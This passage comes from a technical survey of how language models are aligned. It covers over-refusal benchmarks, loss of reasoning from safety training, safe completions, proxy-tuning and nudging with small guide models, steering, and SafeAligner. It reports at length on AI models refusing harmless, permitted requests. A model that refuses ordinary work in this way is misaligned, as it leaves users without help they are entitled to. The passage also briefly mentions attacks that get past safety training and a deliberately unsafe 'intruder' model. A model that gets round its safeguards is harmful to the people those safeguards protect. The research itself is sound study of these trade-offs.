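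Even separate vectors interfere with one another. In a version of Llama-3.2-3B, the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. Adding vectors for honesty and psychological support lowered these scores to 1.01 and 2.67. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully resolve such conflicts. Still, both scores stayed above their starting values, which is evidence against the idea that one objective can improve only at the other's expense.

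### Over-refusal across models

XSTest has become too easy to distinguish between good models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe prompts properly, and introduces a benchmark with 80,000 safe prompts. The researchers had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write harmful prompts and rewrite each one as several harmless prompts on a similar theme. They kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

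Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Cui and colleagues conclude that safety comes with over-refusal in most models. Successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo show this trade-off. The first refused 57.4% of a hard subset of the safe prompts and the last only 12.7%, but the last also refused just 62% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4-turbo is an exception, since it also refused 12.7% of the hard subset but was considerably safer.

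These results also test whether small models have a worse balance than large ones from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model, safe prompts refused (%) | Larger model, safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 87.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 69.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 31.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B and 72B | 39.2 | 46.9 |

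The smaller model refused more safe prompts in three families and fewer in two. A guide from Llama 3.1 might therefore make a large model refuse many more safe prompts than direct alignment would. Llama-2-7B-chat, the guide in most of the early experiments, refused often, but its 70B counterpart refused even more often, so guidance may not have caused more refusals than direct alignment would have.

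The percentages are high partly because Cui and colleagues limited the hard subset to prompts that at least three leading models had refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also shows how much selection matters, since prompts picked close to the point where models switch from answering to refusing had average refusal rates well above those on the ordinary OR-Bench pool. Such rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a user will encounter a mistaken refusal.

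Safety training doesn't always increase over-refusal much, even on the hard prompts. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a safety-trained model refused 1.86% of 913 such prompts, compared with 1.33% for the Mistral-7B model it started from. The detector checked only for standard refusal phrases near the start of a response, so it could have missed refusals that were worded differently or came later.

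Written instructions can also shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful prompts but about 55% more harmless ones. The same instruction made Mistral's large model refuse about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. The tuning difference can include the effect of an instruction given to the guide, as it did in Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, so some of a pair's over-refusal could come from that instruction.

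*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), the newest comparison, generates new prompts so that models can't have seen them in training. It bases the harmful prompts on documented incidents and the harmless ones on material from Wikipedia. The table shows six of the 14 models in the main results, some of which now have successors.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
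|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85.5 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5 | 100.0 |

Across all 14 models, the safer ones still tend to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 between safety and over-refusal. But the trade-off has become much smaller for some models. Claude 4.5 scored six points lower on safety than Claude 3.5, while the share of harmless prompts it answered was 29 points higher. A correlation across models from different companies also partly reflects how cautious each company wanted to be, and it can't show how large the trade-off is within any one model.

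Gemma 3's 1B model is especially relevant to guidance. Its two scores are almost the same as Claude 4.5's, so a very small model can have a good balance between refusing and answering. But it avoided false answers to factual questions only 46.4% of the time, compared with 91.8% for Claude 4.5. The 27B Gemma was less safe than the 1B model, apparently because it sometimes added an ethical warning and then provided the harmful content in full. On an older, fixed set of prompts, however, the 1B model refused about 16% of harmless requests and the 27B model only 5%, so the 1B model's good balance may depend on the test.

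Averaging hides the trade-off in some safety scores. Deniz and colleagues point out that HELM Safety, a widely used collection of tests, includes XSTest in its mean score. A model that refuses more scores higher on the other tests and lower on XSTest, so its mean can stay the same while its behaviour changes a great deal.

Refusal tests also miss harm from requests that look harmless. When Deniz and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a confidential record, the responses leaked private details 93.9% of the time on average. Database-style questions, which look more suspicious, caused leaks only 14.9% of the time. The models complied with the paraphrasing requests because nothing about them looked harmful, and making the models more cautious in general would be a clumsy fix.

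### Reasoning lost to safety training

Models that reason at length before answering can lose some of their reasoning ability when developers train them to be safer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. The responses in one version had a short, fixed piece of thinking before the refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, had a long chain of thought. The reasoning score below averages three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column is the share of harmful questions from BeaverTails that received a harmful answer.

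| Model | Reasoning, correct (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain removed about half the harmful answers, with a seven-point drop in reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this loss a "safety tax" and say it seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

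That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. The safety stage included no mathematics or science to preserve what the model had learned, and the direct refusals taught it to think very briefly. Reasoning training had done similar damage to safety, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers. Both losses look like later training overwriting earlier training. In another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by eight points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. "Tax" is the wrong word for that loss, because the training did not make the model safer.

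The choice of data also mattered. Training on SafeChain lowered the science test score of a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what the model already wrote. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less, by under nine points.

Later work aims to make models safer without weakening their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* measures the loss of reasoning ability, known as the safety tax, as the drop in reasoning score relative to the same model before safety training. Its method teaches the model to reason about safety, selects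 training prompts of moderate difficulty and then uses several rewards that a program can check.

For a guided pair, the effect of this tax would depend on which small model is subtracted from the safety-trained one. If it is the reasoning model just before safety training, the tuning difference contains the refusals and the lost reasoning but none of the reasoning gained earlier. If it is the model from before reasoning training, the difference also contains that gain. Even then, the net change in reasoning is negative in Huang and colleagues' worst case, where the score fell from 40.8% to 32.5% over both stages of training. Nobody in these studies tried such a model as a guide, but it would probably be a poor one.

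### Rewarding more than a refusal

OpenAI's work on safe completions gives the best evidence that a different training objective can reduce the conflict. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. The helpfulness score covers both direct help, which is doing what the user asked, and indirect help, such as clearly explaining the problem or offering a safe alternative. A model can therefore earn a good reward on a request it must refuse, which was missing from Bai and colleagues' data.

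Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. A comparison of this method with refusal training used two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in which of the two methods trained them. Human reviewers saw the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written which.

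| Training | Rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 87 | 30 |
| Safe completions | 90 | 53 |

The reviewers called the remaining comparisons ties. They did not use OpenAI's safety rules, which makes the result more convincing than one from an automatic judge applying the rules used in training. The share of responses they considered clearly unsafe also fell by a third. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, including some harmless prompts, the two models were about equally safe, and the new method raised helpfulness by around half a point on a four-point scale.

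The size of the gain depends on what counts as help. Automatic scores rose by more than one point on openly malicious prompts but by much less on harmless and ambiguous ones. A bare refusal received the lowest score, and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives scored higher, so much of the improvement on malicious prompts comes from better refusals. These are useful, but they aren't the same as recovering lost competence, and the comparison did not include mathematics or general knowledge. The smaller gains on harmless prompts are closer to what a guided pair needs.

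Unsafe responses also became less harmful. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to the biological prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the refusal-trained o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so not all of this difference is due to the new training. In the controlled pair, the new method did slightly worse on one group of prompts, malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though the extra failures were probably mild.

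### The part that better training can't remove

Some requests would still cause a conflict for a model that made no mistakes. A security researcher and a criminal can ask for the same working exploit in the same words. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who send a request mean harm, a full answer is worth *b* to each of the others, and each misuse does damage *h*. Answering does more good than harm only if

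$$
(1-p)\,b > p\,h
$$

If *h* is large enough, refusing is right even when almost everyone asking is honest, although the honest majority then gets no help. Training can't change this as long as the model sees only the request. Safe completions reduce the loss to honest users by giving the part of the answer that carries little risk. Learning more about who is asking can also help.

Anthropic's current top models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Mythos is available to organisations that have passed a vetting process, while Fable is open to everyone and has stricter limits on cybersecurity and biology. These limits come largely from classifiers outside the model, unlike the trained refusals in a guide model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

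Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set the first version's safeguards cautiously in June. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The September release was more capable at cyberattacks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company chose a wider safety margin, accepting that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, puts the loss at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two versions have identical weights, so a loss like this can't come from damage to the model's knowledge.

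By November the number of blocks had fallen again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were recognition errors that protected no one. The count includes justified blocks, so it isn't a rate of over-refusal. It also doesn't cover the model's own trained behaviour. The September system card describes the safety results for that behaviour as mixed compared with the previous version.

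The evidence suggests that the inherent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is small and limited to requests whose harm depends on facts the model doesn't have. Developers appear to create a larger conflict by using coarse labels, narrow training data and rewards that score refusal as the best possible reply. A guide can pass both conflicts on to the larger model. A better-trained guide should reduce the second, and the Gemma results suggest that it need not be large, provided that alignment hasn't reduced its general ability.

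## Setting the strength and content of the correction

Operators can rebalance a guided pair while it runs by changing a few weights. The weights are easiest to see after regrouping the terms of the tuning-difference rule. Up to a constant that the softmax removes, the log-probability of the next token is

$$
\log p_{\text{small base}} + \gamma\left(\log p_{\text{large}} - \log p_{\text{small base}}\right) + \sum_i \alpha_i\left(\log p_{\text{guide } i} - \log p_{\text{small base}}\right)
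$$

The weight γ scales what the larger base model adds, and each α scales what one guide learned during alignment. With a single guide and both weights set to one, the formula is the ordinary rule. An operator can raise or lower α, divide it between several guides, or change γ. Replacing the small base model in the last bracket with a different model changes both the content and the size of the correction.

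### Turning up the strength

Liu and colleagues tested guidance strength on TruthfulQA by varying α from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of true answers rose throughout, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a little guidance helps the base model address the question and that more leads to refusals.

Both results can have the same cause. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model that declines to answer more often scores higher for truthfulness without knowing more.

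The sweep did not measure harmful responses or over-refusal, but the formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. We can apply it to the harmful request from the worked example and to a harmless request that looks harmful. For the harmless request, we assume that both base models refuse 1% of the time and the guide refuses 20% of the time, which are again invented numbers.

| Guidance strength | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless request |
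|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 40% | 5% |
| α = 1 | 96% | 20% |
| α = 2 | over 99.9% | 86% |

Raising the strength α from 1 to 2 increases the refusal rate by about four points on the harmful request and by 66 points on the harmless one. At α = 2, the pair refuses the harmless request more than four times as often as the guide does. A high strength turns a guide's slight tendency to refuse into a near-certain refusal, so the pair can often refuse harmless requests even if the guide alone seldom does.

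### Whether a mild correction is cheap

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason to expect mild interventions to improve alignment more than they reduce helpfulness. They study steering, which involves only one model, with no guide. Steering adds a vector, with strength *r*, to the model's internal activations at several layers during generation. The vector comes from comparing the model's activations on contrasting texts, such as safe and unsafe responses to the same harmful instructions.

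They define alignment, *B*, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness, *P*, is the probability of a correct answer to a question that has one. With *B*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>0</sub> as the values before steering, and their constants gathered into *k*, *a* and *c*, the two main results are

$$
B(r) \ge \tanh\left(kr + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\right), \qquad
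P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + a(1-P_0)(1 + c\,r^2)}
$$

When the correction strength *r* is small, the bound on alignment rises in proportion to *r*, and the bound on helpfulness falls in proportion to *r*². Halving *r* would then give up half of the gain in alignment but avoid three quarters of the loss in helpfulness.

The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final activations is proportional to *r*, which is realistic only for small strengths.
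- On a request that involves the behaviour in question, the change raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least a fixed margin for each unit of change.
- On an unrelated question, the change is random with respect to the right and wrong answers, so it favours neither.

The loss is quadratic because the shifts are assumed to be random. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises one's logit by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. After exponentiation, one gains 10.5% in weight and the other loses 9.5%. These changes nearly cancel, so the combined weight grows by only 0.5%. If the shifts are ten times as large, they cancel much less, and the combined weight grows by 54%, roughly a hundred times as much.

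Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B, steering the base model away from harmful and racist responses and the chat model towards them. They measured helpfulness as the probability of the right answer on MMLU questions, and used programming problems as a second test. At a steering strength of 2.5, alignment had changed sign for every behaviour, while the loss on MMLU was still moderate. Programming performance peaked near zero strength and fell off roughly parabolically. The shapes of the curves fit the theory better than the rates do. They found a constant *k* between 0.5 and 3 by fitting the alignment results, but between 0.1 and 0.4 by estimating it from the model's activations.

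The helpfulness theorem alone does not rule out that mild steering improves a model's answers. With *a* at 0.25, a value the paper uses for illustration, the upper bound at zero strength is 86% for a model that answers correctly 60% of the time. The alignment result is least useful for a model that almost always complies. If a base model refuses 2% of the time, *B*<sub>0</sub> is −0.96, and the bound at first rises only about 8% as fast as it does in the middle of the range, so steering must be fairly strong before the linear gains begin.

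The result applies to a guided pair only by analogy. The analogy holds in that the change in the logits at any given position is exactly proportional to α, and a guide that has learned to refuse does raise refusals relative to compliance. But the tuning difference is not random on unrelated questions, because alignment also teaches a model how to answer them. Guidance raised Llama-2-70B's GSM8K score from 9.6% to 32.0%, whereas random noise would have lowered it. If alignment instead made the small model consistently worse at something, as with the factual question in the worked example, the correction raises the wrong answer relative to the right one every time, and the loss is proportional to α even when α is small.

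Wolf and colleagues similarly show that a single step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering, but many steps on several behaviours add up to a large change that need not act as noise on other tasks. They leave that case to future work. A tuning difference comes from this kind of many-step training, so the theorem does not guarantee that a low α causes little loss of helpfulness or that the loss grows quadratically.

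### Mixing a helpful guide with a harmless one

A single α scales everything the guide learned. To adjust helpfulness and harmlessness separately, Mitchell and colleagues trained two guides from Llama-2-7B, one on the helpfulness split of HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness split. They then weighted the two tuning differences by λ and 1 − λ:

$$
p(\text{next token}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}\;\frac{p_{\text{helpful}}^{\,\lambda}\;p_{\text{harmless}}^{\,1-\lambda}}{p_{\text{small base}}}
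$$

At λ = 1 only the helpful guide influences the output of the base model, and at λ = 0 only the harmless one does. GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness and for the likelihood of causing harm. Across different values of λ, the scores formed a smooth frontier on which more helpful settings also produced more harmful responses. When the researchers replaced the 7B base model with the 70B one and kept the same guides, the whole frontier improved. The guided model could be more helpful at the same rate of harmful responses, or less harmful at the same level of helpfulness.

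This is possible because λ and the size of the base model affect helpfulness in different ways. Raising λ makes the pair more likely to comply with requests, which increases both help and harm. A larger base model has more knowledge, so it answers ordinary questions better without any change in which requests it complies with. An operator can keep all of that gain in helpfulness, or give up some of it by lowering λ to reduce harm. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that enlarging the base model mainly improves factual accuracy. They also did not train a 70B model directly for each objective, so the experiment shows how much a larger base model improves guidance but not how much worse guidance is than direct training.

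Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, remove the need for a small base model. They train each guide so that its own log-probability for a response is the reward, which makes the rule

$$
p(\text{next token}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}} \prod_i p_{\text{guide } i}^{\,\alpha_i/\beta}
$$

where β is the KL penalty from the derivation of emulated fine-tuning and the α terms are the weights on the objectives. They prove that this form can express any preference an ordinary reward model can. Any set of rewards becomes a set of log-probabilities after subtracting the right constant for each prompt, and a constant that is the same for every response does not affect which one the model prefers.

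This method needs several guides running at once when there are several objectives. *PARM* (2025) instead uses one guide, which has some parameters for each objective and blends them according to the chosen weights. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shares all of the guide's parameters between the objectives and uses the weights to scale and shift the guide's internal features. In a test with three objectives and a 13B model, UniARM generated 128 tokens in 8.7 seconds, while GenARM took 18.6 seconds.

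The comparison covers the three methods at eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using guides trained from Alpaca-7B. The table gives the hypervolume, the area a frontier covers beyond a fixed reference point; larger values are better.

| Guide | Guiding Alpaca-7B | Guiding Alpaca-65B |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.7 | 111.7 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 120.9 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 131.8 |

The larger model improved the frontier for every method, as in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. But the best guide did better with the 7B model than either of the other guides did with the 65B model, and it gained only 2% from the larger model. Two reward models scored these responses, and they may have missed some of the factual errors that a larger model avoids. Alpaca had also already learned to follow instructions, so the guides could add less to it than to a base model. The helpfulness scorer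 came from the BeaverTails project, which defines helpfulness without regard to harm, so some of the conflict between the two scores results from that definition.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also mixes predictions with adjustable weights but uses fully fine-tuned models for the different objectives. Xie and colleagues left this method out of the 65B test because of the training cost.

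### Two scores or one

The advantage of a single guide may have to do with when each objective should matter. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, provide clearer evidence of this, using small reward models instead of a tuning difference. At each step, their method takes the large model's most probable next tokens, lets the model continue each one for a short stretch, and scores the results by

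$$
\text{score} = \log p_{\text{large}}(\text{text so far}) + w\,h(\text{text with continuation})
$$

where *h* is the reward and *w* its weight. It keeps the token with the highest score. The researchers trained three reward models of only 125 million parameters on HH-RLHF, one on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. With these they guided MPT-7B-instruct, a model that already followed instructions.

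Human annotators judged the responses. HarmfulQ is a set of malicious questions.

| Weight on harmlessness / helpfulness | HarmfulQ, harmless (%) | HH-RLHF, harmless (%) | HH-RLHF, helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| 1 / 0 | 100 | 57 | 23 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 100 | 57 | 34 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 77 | 57 | 48 |
| 0.25 / 0.5 | 43 | 40 | 67 |
| 0 / 1 | 20 | 37 | 77 |
| One reward model trained on both | 100 | 67 | 67 |

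The 0.5 in the fifth row may be a misprint for 0.75, since the other pairs of weights add up to one.

Changing the weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness and worsened the other, much as changing λ does. Guidance for harmlessness alone made the model less helpful than it was without guidance. The reward model trained on both kinds of data did much better than any mixture. The mixture with the same helpfulness score gave harmless responses to only 43% of the HarmfulQ questions, compared with 100% for the reward model trained on both.

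A weighted sum applies the same trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness to every request, while a reward model trained on both kinds of data can learn to score ordinary and harmful questions differently, as Bai and colleagues' larger preference models apparently did. Separate weights are more convenient for the operator, but on this evidence a guide trained on both objectives together is better.

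The same paper directly compares guidance with training. The researchers used the reward model trained on both objectives to guide Dolly-v2-3B, and then to provide the reward for training Dolly-v2-3B by reinforcement learning.

| Dolly-v2-3B | HarmfulQ, harmless (%) | HH-RLHF, helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 | 43 |
| Guidance | 83 | 53 |
| Training | 80 | 70 |
| Both | 93 | 70 |

Guidance matched training on harmlessness but achieved only 37% of training's gain in helpfulness. Both methods used the same reward model, so a difference in preference data can't explain the gap. Guidance may fall short because it chooses only among tokens that are already likely under the untrained model, while training can change which tokens are likely. Guidance is also slow, since the model has to generate a continuation for every candidate. Using both together gave the best result, so guidance can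 still help an already aligned model.

### Giving the larger model more weight

Raising γ can recover competence without changing the guide. Mitchell and colleagues, who call this weight β, varied it while Llama-2-7b-chat guided the 70B base model on HumanEval, the Python problems that Liu and colleagues call CodexEval. The pair solved 22.0% of the problems at a weight of 1.0, 24.4% at 1.2 and 25.6% at 1.5, while the 70B chat model solved 28.0%. The pair closed 61% of the gap between the small and large chat models' scores at a weight of 1.0, and 84% at 1.5.

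That improvement takes little effort, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it amounts to just six more correct solutions. At higher weights, the answers to ELI5 questions also contained fewer factual errors. GPT-4 rated them somewhat less helpful, though still more helpful than those of the 7B chat model alone. Helpfulness probably fell because the difference between two base models includes everything a larger model learns from ordinary text, so giving it more weight adds knowledge but also more of the habits that alignment is supposed to change.

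This experiment did not measure harm. In the worked example, raising γ to 1.5 hardly affected refusals, because the two base models were about equally unlikely to refuse. If the small base model refused the harmful request 10% of the time instead of 3%, with everything else unchanged, the pair's refusal rate would be 86% at γ = 1 but 72% at γ = 1.5, because the extra weight would amplify the larger model's greater tendency to comply. An operator who raises γ should therefore repeat the safety tests, especially with newer base models, whose refusal rates can differ widely.

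### Contrasting a safe model with an unsafe one

The weights discussed so far change how much of a correction reaches the large model, whereas *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changes the correction's content. It trains a "sentinel" model to respond safely to harmful questions and an "intruder" model to answer the same questions harmfully. Subtracting the intruder's predictions from the sentinel's should leave mainly the difference in safety, because both start from the same model and their training is otherwise nearly the same.

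They began with 1,171 harmful questions from public datasets. GPT-4 wrote the safe responses, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had lost its safety training wrote the harmful ones. After checking the responses by hand, they kept 628 questions, each with one response of either kind. The method combines probabilities instead of logits:

$$
\text{score} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{target}} + \alpha\left(p_{\text{sentinel}} - p_{\text{intruder}}\right)
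$$

where the target is the model that the pair guides. Suppose the target would comply with a harmful request 98% of the time, the sentinel would refuse 99% of the time and the intruder would comply 99% of the time. Refusing then gets the higher score as soon as α exceeds 0.33. On an ordinary question where the sentinel and the intruder agree exactly, the bracket is zero and the target's most probable token stays on top at any α below one.

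The published method ends with a softmax over these scores, which works only if the software always picks the top token, as it did in the experiments. The scores all lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax makes tens of thousands of tokens almost equally likely, and drawing one at random would produce gibberish.

The main tests covered three target models that were already aligned, each with a sentinel and an intruder of the same size. GPT-4 scored safety under five kinds of attack designed to get past safety training, and general quality on two sets of ordinary prompts, MT-Bench and Just-Eval. All scores run from 1 to 5, and each cell gives the score without and with the method.

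| Target model | Safety | MT-Bench | Just-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.37 → 4.92 | 4.24 → 4.26 | 4.62 → 4.58 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1.83 → 4.24 | 3.79 → 3.76 | 4.49 → 4.27 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 → 4.82 | 4.21 → 4.02 | 4.56 → 4.49 |

Safety improved greatly where it had been poor, and quality fell by no more than 5%. But the quality scores are less precise than they look. Elsewhere the paper reports an MT-Bench score of 4.19 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat without any defence, which is 0.4 higher than in this comparison. That difference is much larger than any the method caused.

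Across four sizes of Qwen1.5, training the sentinel on safe responses lowered its standalone MT-Bench scores by 30% to 46%, mostly because it had learned to refuse. The combined system's scores fell far less, presumably because the intruder's equally narrow training had caused similar damage, and the subtraction removed the damage they shared. Subtracting an ordinary base model would have left all of that damage in the correction. The drawback is that the operator has to create and keep a model that readily answers harmful questions.

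Huang, Zhao and colleagues also tried a 0.5B sentinel and intruder on Qwen1.5 chat models of up to 7B. Safety scores rose by more than 25% at every size. As they raised α from 0.3 to 0.8, safety rose and general quality fell for all the models, although the 4B and 7B models lost less quality at high α. The best compromise was between 0.4 and 0.6. That range doesn't apply to proxy-tuning, where α multiplies differences between logits and has no upper limit.

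These target models could already follow instructions. A base model cannot, and this correction would not add that ability, because whatever question-answering ability the sentinel and the intruder share cancels out. To use the contrast with a base model, an operator would probably have to add it to an ordinary tuning difference and weight the two separately. The operator could then raise the safety weight without also magnifying everything else the chat guide had learned.

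## Letting the small model write selected tokens

Proxy-tuning adjusts the large model's predictions at every token. Another approach has the two models take turns, with each token coming from just one of them. The large base model writes most of the response, and the guide writes the opening, or single words where the base model seems to need guidance. Like averaging, these methods use no small base model to cancel out the gaps in the guide's knowledge, but those gaps can affect only the words the guide writes and the later text those words influence.

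### One word at a time

Nudging, the method that Fei and colleagues propose, brings in the guide when the base model is uncertain, because that is where base and aligned models most often disagree. It repeats three steps:

1. The base model predicts the next token. If its most probable token reaches a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the base model writes it and moves on.
2. If not, the guide reads the prompt and the response so far, and drafts the next 16 tokens.
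3. If the guide finishes its response within those 16 tokens, the method adds the whole draft and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes.

The guide supplies whole words because part of a word can mislead the base model. The Llama-2 guide often opened with "Sure", which the base model turned into "Surely", and this usually made the answers worse. Exchanging words also lets models with different vocabularies work together.

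Base models often keep writing after they have answered a question, which the guide can prevent by ending the response. When asked how many slices of apple three people ate, Llama-2-70b on its own answered 3 and then repeated the question. With the guide's help, it worked through the problem, reached the correct answer of 6 and stopped.

Nudging beat direct alignment on average over eleven tasks for two of the three model families. Two of the eleven tasks are puzzles on which the aligned models had unusual trouble. In one, the model must work out which way up a coin ends after several people flip it or leave it alone, and the large aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. In the other, the model must join the last letters of several words. The table shows the averages with and without these puzzles, and the intervention rate on just-eval-instruct, a set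 of open-ended instructions.

| Family | All 11 tasks, Nudging / aligned directly | Without the puzzles, Nudging / aligned directly | Tokens from the guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.9 / 56.7 | 60.0 / 61.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 70.3 / 74.4 | 71.6 / 80.6 | 5.5 |
| OLMo | 40.8 / 39.2 | 44.6 / 42.9 | 17.9 |

When the puzzles are excluded, Nudging falls slightly behind direct alignment for Llama-2, and its deficit for Gemma-2 grows from four points to nine. That is still a strong result for a 2B guide that writes only about one token in twenty. On the last-letter puzzle, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7% alone and its guide scored 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. Apparently the large model had the ability to solve the puzzle but didn't use it without help from the guide, which couldn't solve it alone.

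On GSM8K, Llama-2-70b with Nudging scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of its chat version. Nudging closed 90% of the gap even when measured from the guide's own score of 25.5%, whereas proxy-tuning closed 31% by the same measure in Liu and colleagues' test. Most of this difference seems to come from how the two methods were tested. When Fei and colleagues ran proxy-tuning with their own prompts on 200 questions, it scored 42.5%, compared with 47.5% for Nudging.

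Nudging's average lead over proxy-tuning was largest for Gemma-2, at almost ten points, but more than half of that came from the last-letter puzzle. Proxy-tuning was slightly better on all three sets of mathematics problems. It was also at a disadvantage because it could use only the 100 most probable tokens from each model.

### How safe the nudged models are

Fei and colleagues measured safety by having GPT-4o rate responses to the malicious requests in just-eval-instruct from 1 to 5. In their chart, the nudged models score far above the base models and about the same as the aligned ones. A refusal gets full marks, so the test would not reveal whether a model refuses too often.

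Comparing Nudging with prompting gives some indirect evidence about over-refusal. Fei and colleagues also tried to align the base models using a prompt with three example exchanges instead of a guide model. The prompt scored slightly better than Nudging on open-ended instructions for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but it made OLMo decline harmless questions as unsafe. On a set of commonsense questions, OLMo scored 3.1% with the prompt and 68.5% with Nudging. Nudging evidently did not cause refusals on that scale, though a moderate number of its wrong answers could still be refusals.

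Nudging can still miss a refusal when the base model is confident about complying, as happens in the worked example. The base model would also answer that example's factual question without help, so Nudging would keep the base model's 75% accuracy, whereas proxy-tuning lowered it to 44%.

### Nudging with newer models

In Fei and colleagues' tests with Gemma-2, a larger guide helped little, while a larger base model helped a lot. They take this as further evidence that alignment adds only minor abilities. But their results with Llama 3, some of which are in the table, suggest that this depends on how developers train the guide.

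| Model | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP, arithmetic problems (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 39.7 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, guide alone | 73.3 | 78.0 | 64.9 |
| Nudging | 68.5 | 70.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82.8 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

Adding a base model almost nine times the guide's size made the answers to mathematics problems worse. Meta had trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models specifically in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The guide was therefore better at these problems than the base model, but Nudging let it write only a minority of the words. The larger model still helped a little on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

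Another failure shows how a single word can spoil a response. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70b alone tried, producing "You are a young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" before it got stuck repeating itself. The nudged model said it would give a sentence with all words starting with Y, but wrote "You are a helpful assistant," in which only the first word does.

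*On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) retests both methods on newer models, using three sets of mathematics problems and two of commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy, using the better of two thresholds for Nudging.

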